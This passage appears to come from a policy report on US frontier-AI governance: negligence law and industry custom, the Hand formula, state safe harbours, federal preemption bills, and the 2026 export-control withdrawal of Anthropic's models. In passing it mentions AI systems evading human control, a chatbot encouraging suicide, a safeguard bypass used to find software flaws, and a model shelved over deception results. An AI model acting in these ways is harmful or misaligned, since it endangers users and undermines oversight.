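- The owner suffered damage that the law recognises, normally injury to people or property. A reckless release that hurts nobody gives nobody a claim.

Industry practice matters most to breach. The standard of care is what a reasonable firm would have done, and the easiest evidence of that is what other firms do. If rival developers test for three weeks, a developer that tests for two days looks careless. If its rivals also test for two days, it can argue that its testing was reasonable, though matching them doesn't settle the question. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety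 standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence.

Practice can also affect causation, since the developer might argue that it could not have foreseen the criminal's attack. Many frontier companies acknowledge that criminals could misuse their models, some in their own safety frameworks. Van der Merwe and colleagues think these acknowledgments make misuse easier to call foreseeable.

Doctors and lawyers face a different rule, called customary care. A doctor who follows an accepted practice has normally taken enough care, even if other doctors disagree with that practice. Choi suggests that this rule may suit AI developers better, because their methods are changing too fast for a court to identify a single reasonable one. Developers' customary practices would then set the standard of care, except for obviously unacceptable conduct. Courts will probably resist applying this rule to AI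 developers. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, point out that AI engineers, unlike doctors, have no licence to lose and no professional body to discipline them.

### The T.J. Hooper and the Hand formula

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Some tug crews, but not all, carried radios. The tugs' owner could cite earlier cases in which courts had treated industry custom as decisive.

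Judge Learned Hand nevertheless found the tugs' owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts "must in the end say what is required". Courts have since treated custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

The facts were easier than Hand's language suggests, because some tugs already carried radios. He did not have to blame the owner for omitting a precaution that nobody took. A plaintiff suing an AI developer is also better placed if at least one rival takes the precaution, since that proves it is possible. For example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would make it harder for other developers to argue that cancelling a launch over poor results on deception is impossible.

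Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain the tugboat decision by the cost of a receiver compared with the value of the cargo lost without one. Hand turned this kind of comparison into a formula in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only lowers the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

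A $2 million test that cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.05 percentage points would save an expected $5 million (0.0005 × $10 billion). Because that is more than the test costs, omitting it is negligent even if no rival runs it. If the test cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save an expected $1 million, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

The answer changes at 0.02 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely. Juries usually hear a general instruction about reasonable care rather than a formula. So a jury that can't estimate P may well rely on rivals' practice, even though the formula gives it no weight. Choi adds that a court would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. A new safety test that only one laboratory uses might be an example.

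Very large losses create another difficulty, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can spend $10 million to lower the risk to 1%, $50 million to lower it to 0.5%, or $200 million to lower it to 0.1%. Under the Hand formula, the developer should choose the $200 million programme, because spending $150 million more than the second option reduces expected damage by a further $800 million.

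Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the two more expensive programmes, because a careful company may escape liability altogether. His figures support this only for the $50 million programme, which costs less than the $10 million programme plus the $50 million expected loss that would remain. The safest programme costs $200 million, but the developer's expected loss with no precautions at all is only $100 million (2% of $5 billion), so a developer that considers only its own money will not buy it.

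### The claim that voluntary standards already have legal force

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. They start from the tugboat case, in which the court asked what was reasonable rather than what was common. They then presume that the AI Risk Management Framework describes reasonable practice, because NIST, the federal standards agency that wrote it, consulted widely and has a reputation for fairness. A companion document suggests that developers should have a plan to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many frontier companies did not appear to have one, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies already seem to be breaching a duty of care.

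This shows only that a court may consider the framework, not that it must follow it. If judges can reject the custom of a whole industry, they can also reject a voluntary standard. The framework is also too loose to settle many disputes. Companies are meant to apply it as best suits their needs, and Choi notes that it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer that judged its own risks acceptable could say it had followed the framework. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing plan caused an injury.

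The argument is more useful against Anthropic, which removed the language implying a pause from its policy in February 2026. Someone injured by a later Anthropic model could cite NIST's suggestion and the company's old policy as evidence that a reasonable developer plans for a pause. Anthropic could respond with its published reasons for the change, and a jury would have to weigh them.

The Future of Privacy Forum goes further than Kierans and colleagues, stating that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. But the two decisions it quotes on that point involve a school district and a cruise line, and in its more detailed discussion it says only that courts "can" use such frameworks. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts have adopted few of the new AI standards.

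### State laws that make compliance a defence

Legislatures can give a voluntary standard more force than courts do. Texas offers AI developers and deployers (businesses that use AI systems) an affirmative defence if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even when the alleged facts are true. Colorado's original AI Act contained a similar defence and also required deployers to align their risk management with a recognised framework. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.

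These defences would not have protected the developer in the factory case. Colorado's defence applied to actions brought by the state attorney general, and the Texas defence is part of a statute that only the attorney general enforces. Neither stops an injured person from suing for negligence.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, all pending when the Future of Privacy Forum described them, would go much further by protecting developers from product liability suits, in which an injured person claims that a product was defective. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet that includes the system's known risks and adversarial test results.

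These bills could let a developer avoid a suit by following the industry's best practices, even though a jury applying Hand's rule could find those practices too lax. The industry would therefore largely determine the conditions of its own immunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such conditional shields reduce the incentive to exceed the required standard and could "ossify" safety practice while the field is still young.

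A rebuttable presumption is a milder alternative. Texas law presumes that a car maker is not liable if it met federal safety standards, but in a case against Toyota the plaintiff could rebut the presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public.

### What the reported cases show

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed court decisions to test how much legal weight standards carry. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for design-defect cases that mentioned safety standards. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases with a relevant discussion of standards. The cases come from many jurisdictions and involve products such as ladders, bicycle helmets and cars.

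Courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely treat noncompliance as enough by itself to establish liability. In a Michigan case against an electricity company, the court treated the industry's safety code and the company's internal standards as "mere evidence" of negligence. The company's failure to meet a condition of a government permit counted for more, because courts can treat a breach of a legal requirement as negligence in itself. In a Georgia case, the jury could consider international standards when deciding whether a machine was defective, but only as "one of the factors."

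Compliance carried more weight when the plaintiff could not point to a concrete safer alternative. It also often protected companies from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. At the other extreme, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that manufacturers cannot use compliance to show that a design was safe in strict product liability cases, where the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Given these differences, the Future of Privacy Forum's claim that following NIST or international standards can decide most strict liability cases seems too strong.

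A standard's date also affects what it can prove. A Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry widely knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Similarly, a safety test that developers adopt in 2026 might help prove that a company could have run it in 2025, without proving that the company should have known to do so.

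Hurwitz and Lu say that their survey sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometric analysis. It leaves out unreported decisions and cases that settled without a reported ruling. The survey therefore shows how judges reason about standards, but it cannot show how often following common practice protects a company, especially if lawyers turn down cases against companies that followed it.

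The survey's individual citations need checking. After a person had summarised the cases and written an outline, ChatGPT looked for further patterns and drafted the findings, which Hurwitz then revised. At least one footnote in the published article appears to merge two different cases. The main finding is still credible because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and with the standard legal reference works.

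The best example from AI is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida suit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering society's classification of driving automation, under which Autopilot was "level 2", meaning that the driver must supervise at all times. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the classification as unfairly prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025.

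The case is a weak test of compliance, because the classification defines terms and does not set a required level of safety. It does support the finding that most surprised Hurwitz and Lu, that courts often treat standards first as a problem of evidence. The lawyers argued over whether the jury should hear about the classification, and nobody had to decide whether it set the standard of care. In a separate class action about Tesla's marketing, the same automation levels helped frame a dispute over what a buyer would understand by "full self-driving".

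### The incentive not to look for risks

A developer's own test results can become a plaintiff's best evidence. Suppose a company suspects that its model can help someone make a weapon. If it tests thoroughly, confirms the ability and releases the model anyway, it has created a record that it foresaw the danger. Without the test, a plaintiff may struggle to prove what the company knew. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore warn that companies may try to minimise their legal exposure instead of the actual risk.

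Ramakrishnan sees this as a basic flaw in relying on tort law for frontier AI. Any company that sells a dangerous product has some reason to avoid looking for its risks, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to look because they have most of the expertise and the most advanced models. Some of the worst risks, such as a system that evades human control, are also still poorly understood. If liability discourages companies from investigating them, it impedes the work that Ramakrishnan considers most urgent.

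But a company that avoids testing also takes a legal risk. Under the Hand formula, skipping a cheap and useful test is negligent, and careful testing can help to prove reasonable care. Several suits against OpenAI allege that it tested too little, compressing months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Fear of liability plausibly discourages companies from testing, but the size of that effect is unknown. Neither work measures how often it stops an investigation, and developers sometimes publish alarming findings, as OpenAI did about the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra.

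Courts do not usually treat a voluntary policy as a duty to outsiders unless someone relied on it or it increased the risk. But plaintiffs can use a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence when the departure makes harm more likely. This probably gives developers another reason to promise less, in addition to the penalties under SB 53.

Legislatures could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or specifying that doing so counts as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan would consider extra damages against developers that fail to discover and disclose an injury their model caused, or that do not employ independent evaluators. He also raises the possibility of penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if it had omitted a precaution that at least one comparable company used and that would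 plausibly have prevented the harm. Developers would then be measured against the most careful comparable company.

Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough. He now thinks there is an urgent need for rules that require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with independent checks. In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge while understanding of AI safety was still at an early stage.

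### How far courts can override the industry

Negligence law reinforces common precautions more than common omissions. Once most developers run a test, a company that drops it gives future plaintiffs strong evidence of negligence. If no developer runs the test, a court can still find the omission negligent, but the plaintiff can't point to a competitor that took more care.

Challenging an industry's practice in court usually takes expert witnesses, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to. Ramakrishnan notes that leading independent evaluators depend on the companies for access to their models, which gives them a reason not to testify against them. He proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. This rule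 would make it easier to challenge the industry's practice without relying on its experts.

Courts also get few chances to reject an industry practice, because most viable claims settle before judgment. The prominent suits over Character.AI's companion chatbots, for example, ended without an appeals court ruling on the standard of care. Even a verdict against one developer gives other developers limited guidance. A jury that finds two days of testing too short does not have to say how many days would have been enough, and a jury in another state may disagree.

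The threat of a suit can change behaviour without a verdict. American courts began to admit X-ray images as evidence in the 1890s, when many doctors still saw the technology as little more than a toy. Surgeons were soon advised to X-ray difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in court, and the practice became standard. AI developers may adopt precautions for the same reason if injured people can still sue. That right comes mostly from state law, which Congress can override.

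## How federal preemption can make the absence of rules binding

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which is called preemption. Congress usually uses it to replace many state rules with one national rule. In null preemption, Congress blocks state rules without adding one of its own, so frontier developers' policies would govern and no state could change that.

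### How federal law displaces state law

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, explains that federal law can displace state law through explicit wording or by implication. For example, if Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within ten days and New York required a report within 72 hours, the federal law could displace New York's.

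- **Express preemption** applies if the federal statute names the state laws it displaces. A sentence forbidding states to set their own reporting deadlines would remove New York's.
- **Field preemption** needs no such sentence. It applies if federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add anything. The Supreme Court has found this in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. One reporting deadline would hardly fill a field, but a full federal licensing system for AI models might.
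- **Conflict preemption** applies if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. A developer can obey both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. But if Congress chose ten days so that companies would investigate before reporting, a court might treat New York's deadline as an obstacle.

A statute that preempts some state laws expressly can also preempt others by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules blocked injury claims that the underlying statute's preemption clause did not cover, even though the statute also had a savings clause preserving liability under state common law. A federal AI law could therefore block some negligence claims against developers even if Congress meant to leave negligence law alone.

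Courts sometimes presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and several federal appeals courts no longer use it for express preemption. The wording of the federal statute is therefore usually the best guide to which state laws will survive.

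All these forms of preemption require a federal law. The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, as do agency regulations that a statute authorises. A pending bill cannot preempt state law, and neither can a president's opinion that states should stay out of AI. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Federal price controls on oil had expired, and oil companies argued that Congress had thereby chosen a free market that Puerto Rico could not interfere with by regulating gasoline profits. The Court rejected this argument because there is no preemption "in vacuo", without a constitutional text or federal statute to support it.

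Federal silence alone leaves states free to regulate frontier AI, which is how California could pass SB 53. Congress has to pass a law to stop them.

### Null preemption

In *Null Preemption*, the law professor Nash (2010) coined the term and took his main example from climate policy. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to let states limit greenhouse gases from car exhaust and argued that it could not, or would not, limit them itself. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's arguments in 2007, but two years later the agency had still not acted.

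Nash argues that null preemption is rarely justified. States have a sovereign interest in protecting their citizens, and the federal government usually blocks them because it disagrees about whether regulation is worthwhile, not because they lack a good reason to regulate. He allows a narrow exception when the federal government wants to stop states from imposing costs on one another and the costs of a national rule would exceed its benefits. He wants Congress to limit agencies' freedom to create such regulatory voids, and courts to be sceptical of an agency's claim of null preemption if nothing suggests that Congress supported it.

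Glicksman (2007), in *Nothing is Real*, had already examined "preemption by inaction", also using climate policy. He advises courts never to infer from a conflict between state law and federal policy alone that the federal government has occupied a field it has not regulated. They should find implied preemption only if Congress explicitly gave an agency the power to preempt and the agency clearly and persuasively used it. He advises Congress not to preempt where it has chosen not to regulate, unless state rules inappropriately harm other states or the federal policy works best with no regulation at all.

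Glicksman's second exception could excuse almost any AI moratorium, because a government that wants companies to move quickly can always say that its policy works best without rules. Nash's test is harder to pass because it requires showing that a national rule would do more harm than good.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of fares and routes and barred states from imposing their own. The case for leaving both unregulated was fairly strong, because flights cross state lines and Congress could judge the costs of federal fare control from some 40 years of experience. No comparable record exists for frontier AI.

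Neither scholar's test binds Congress, but the Constitution imposes some limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures. The Court said the airline law was different because it in effect gave airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. A ban on state AI laws could probably survive if a court read it as giving AI companies a similar right.

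### From the moratorium to the executive order

Since 2025, politicians in Washington have tried several ways of displacing state AI laws.

| Measure | State rules affected | What would replace them | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most rules specific to AI | Nothing | 10 years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | Nothing, though it calls for a federal law | Until revoked |
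| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules specifically on developing any AI model | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for frontier developers, plus whistleblower protection | 3 years for the preemption, frameworks and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties with federal minimum requirements, plus emergency powers | No expiry in the sponsors' summary |

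The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was a plain example of null preemption, because it would have blocked state rules without creating a federal safety duty. House Republicans put it in their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. It spared laws that treat AI like any other product, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, but rules written for frontier developers would not. Senators made it a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

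That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort, voted to remove the provision after a compromise collapsed. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but that attempt also failed.

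On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with those laws could lose some broadband funds. Officials were also to draft a proposal to Congress for a single federal framework, which could not call for preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposal, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

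The order could not displace any state law by itself. It gave the task force two main arguments to make in court. The first was that state AI laws conflict with existing federal regulations. That is difficult to show for a law like SB 53, because no federal regulation requires or forbids a safety framework. The second was that state laws interfere unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. This argument needs no federal statute, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the farmers it affected worked outside California.

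Lawsuits and funding threats can still discourage legislators from acting, but they did not stop the main frontier laws. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and New York and Illinois later enacted their own laws.

### The federal bills of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would preempt state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

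The draft Great American AI Act would bar state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and it defines development as what a developer does before deployment. States could still regulate chatbots in use and apply general laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors to assess them twice a year. These duties would expire after three years, as would the preemption unless Congress renewed it.

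The draft's ban on state rules covered all AI models, but its main federal duties covered only frontier developers. For smaller models, it would therefore have created null preemption over much of the development process, blocking state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that listed, among the laws to be preempted, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the same document, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft itself did not distinguish between preempted and federalized laws.

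Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The bill would preserve general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how businesses and individuals use AI. The summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, which is hard to reconcile with the word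 "new".

On paper, the federal duties are stricter than most of the state rules they would replace. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which neither California nor New York does. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order. The duties for large developers would apply to companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They could therefore cover a heavily funded laboratory whose revenue is too low to meet California's $500 million threshold.

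But the bill could still leave gaps that states would be unable to fill:

- The under secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements. If the ban on state rules took effect first, developers would write their frameworks without any minimum in the meantime.
- The under secretary could raise the size thresholds. Developers that dropped out of the federal scheme might then answer to nobody on these subjects.
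- The federal government might simply not use its new powers, as happened with greenhouse gases in Nash's example. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties if they opted in, but they could not write minimum requirements or order a model withdrawn.
- A court might strike down the federal duties and leave the preemption clause standing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review.

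Congress could close the last gap with a sentence making the preemption lapse if the duties fall.

The new bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. According to the forum post, the bill does let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it does not stop a company from firing an employee who uses that channel. California's ban on retaliation might survive, since whistleblower protection is not among the three areas that states may not regulate.

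### After the November 2026 elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had not passed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

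On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes the changes. The bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order corrective action or pause a model when a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately.

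An outline for a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let states keep laws that are stronger than the federal one. Such a law would leave no gap in regulation, because it would add a national minimum and keep any state rule above it. Courts would still have to decide which rule is stronger. New York's deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than California's, but a state's annual audit by any qualified outsider is much harder to compare with a federal system of continuous assessment by licensed ones.

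Trahan's essay also shows why it matters what replaces the state laws. She warns that the 2025 moratorium would have nullified the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, yet her own July bill targeted the same three laws. Her position is consistent only if the federal duties are at least as good as the state duties they displace and the government enforces them.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill with narrower preemption to pass in early 2027 because Democrats now have less need to compromise. With the 56 Senate seats he thought possible, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. But Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can veto any bill. Even on Hashim's most optimistic count, overriding a veto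 would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Democrats may therefore still have to offer preemption to get Trump's signature.

In early December the state laws remained in place, and the federal standard was still a proposal. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (7 December 2026), Smith and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard could follow.

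### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same model in every state should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Federal agencies can also gather expertise that few states could afford.

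Differing state laws on frontier safety have imposed modest costs so far. A developer can usually satisfy both California's and New York's statutes by meeting the stricter deadline, and the statutes' main duties don't apply to small companies, which would find it hardest to pay for legal advice in several states. Illinois's audit requirement adds a real expense, and costs would rise quickly if states began to demand different tests or contradictory designs. The many state AI laws on other subjects are weak evidence of this burden, because the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave those subjects to the states.

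Trahan says that California's law has been in force since January and that many leading AI companies are still based in the state. This is weak evidence that regulation places little burden on AI companies, because companies rarely move within a year and leaving California would not necessarily free them from its law.

The argument that one state's rules affect people in other states is stronger. Trahan and Obernolte wrote in June that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." If a criminal used a model developed in California to attack a power grid in Ohio, Ohio's residents would suffer from any weakness in California's rules but have no vote on them. California also bears much of the cost of regulating its AI industry while people in other states get some of the benefit, so it may regulate too little. Both points support a federal safety rule, but they don't support removing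 state rules before there is one. The 2025 moratorium therefore fails Nash's test. It might have met his condition about costs to other states, but its supporters had not shown that a national rule would do more harm than good, and members of both parties have since drafted one.

### The case against removing state rules first

If Congress preempts first and promises to regulate later, it gives up its best means of getting companies to accept regulation. Companies that face several state laws have a reason to support a federal one. Once the state laws are gone, those companies lose nothing from delay, and a determined minority in the Senate can prolong it. Obernolte's long search for a Democratic partner suggests that this leverage is real. He wanted preemption, and the bill he eventually got also contained audits and penalties.

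State laws are also a source of evidence. CSIS describes the states as laboratories testing different approaches to frontier AI. Illinois's audits, for example, could show whether outside evaluators find problems that companies miss. A moratorium would have prevented those audits, leaving Congress with less evidence for choosing between audit systems.

If Congress instead adds a federal rule first and leaves every state rule in place, companies may have to comply with both, and some Republicans will not vote for such a bill. Passing the federal rule and preemption together, as the FRONTIER Act would, avoids a planned period without rules and gives each side something it wants. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that a law that requires only basic disclosure and stops states from demanding more would be as harmful as no regulation. That overstates the harm,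 because even basic disclosure gives the public and Congress information they would otherwise lack. But a weak federal law with broad preemption could be harder to improve on than federal silence, since states would no longer be able to go further.

### Whether a temporary ban stays temporary

The June draft limited preemption to three years, but the Internet Tax Freedom Act gives critics reason to doubt that they could simply wait it out. In October 1998, Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that discriminated against online trade. States that already taxed access could continue. A commission was supposed to recommend a lasting policy during that time, but it never reached the two-thirds majority required for formal recommendations.

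Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and then several more times for shorter periods. The ban lapsed twice, once for more than a year, and Congress backdated the renewal that followed the longer gap. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent. The states that had kept their old taxes lost that exception in 2020, which made the ban stricter than the original.

At each deadline, letting the ban expire would have looked like raising taxes on people who had grown used to untaxed access. Renewal was also easy for Congress, because the lost revenue would have gone to states and cities. An AI moratorium would create a similar imbalance. By the time it was due to expire, developers would have built their products and budgets around the absence of state rules and would lobby to keep it that way, while the states would bear much of any harm.

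One tax law cannot show how often temporary bans become permanent, especially when it is a natural example because its ban became permanent. A serious AI accident could also turn voters against renewal in a way that untaxed internet access never would. And Congress does sometimes let temporary laws expire for good, as it did in 2004 with its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons.

But the assault weapons law restricted an industry, while the tax law protected one. The Great American AI Act draft would have done both, with safety duties and preemption both expiring after three years. If Congress renewed neither, the states would regain their powers. If it renewed only the preemption, which the industry would have good reason to request, the safety duties would lapse and leave null preemption. The sponsors could make this harder by making each part depend on the other, though a later Congress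 could still separate them.

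## How informal deals between government and companies take the place of legislation

While Congress debated a national standard, the Trump administration began to influence when companies could release frontier models, without any new statute. Between June and September 2026, it did this by using old laws for new purposes, making requests that companies would find awkward to refuse, and collecting public pledges. It decided individual cases but published few general rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this as shaping the industry "without ever spelling out the rules".

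### The June order and its unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

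The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. Those partners get the model after the government's access period, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

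Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute. The institute argues that this record shows the government can get what it needs without coercion. The June order kept access voluntary but let the NSA decide which models the order covers, using criteria the public cannot see.

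An earlier draft of Trump's executive order proposed a 90-day review, as IAPP notes. Trump was due to sign a broader version than the final order on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If so, the calls helped to cut the review period from 90 days to 30 without a vote or public hearing.

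Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A coalition letter released by ARI (2026) in September asked Trump to make it public. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained open, such as which models it covers and who has access to it. A new company approaching the frontier would have trouble learning the terms of this voluntary framework before agreeing to it.

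### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. They can apply inside the United States too, because the rules can treat showing technology to a foreign national as an export.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department used these controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which has more safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

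Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) reports that unnamed officials attributed the discovery to Amazon, and that the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025.

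The directive may still have been justified, because the same bypass is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking. The government could have made this argument publicly. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Bailey wrote that nearly two weeks later, officials had not formally explained why they imposed the restriction or why they lifted it.

In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stated that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing an earlier Mythos model widely. In June, the Commerce Department did something very close to that. The gap in the law was smaller than it looked because the department had a power that it had not yet used on a commercial AI model. The limits of that power are uncertain, and the restriction lasted only 19 days, which gave courts little time to rule on them.

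The department's directive probably did not violate the June order. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing only prevents officials from reading its section on frontier models as authority for licensing, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including export controls. The Center for American Progress calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order, and developers who had relied on the word "voluntary" did have reason to feel misled.

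### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models for a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit and that the company had told officials who the partners were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the government vetted the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" because the company had planned an open one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for an open launch.

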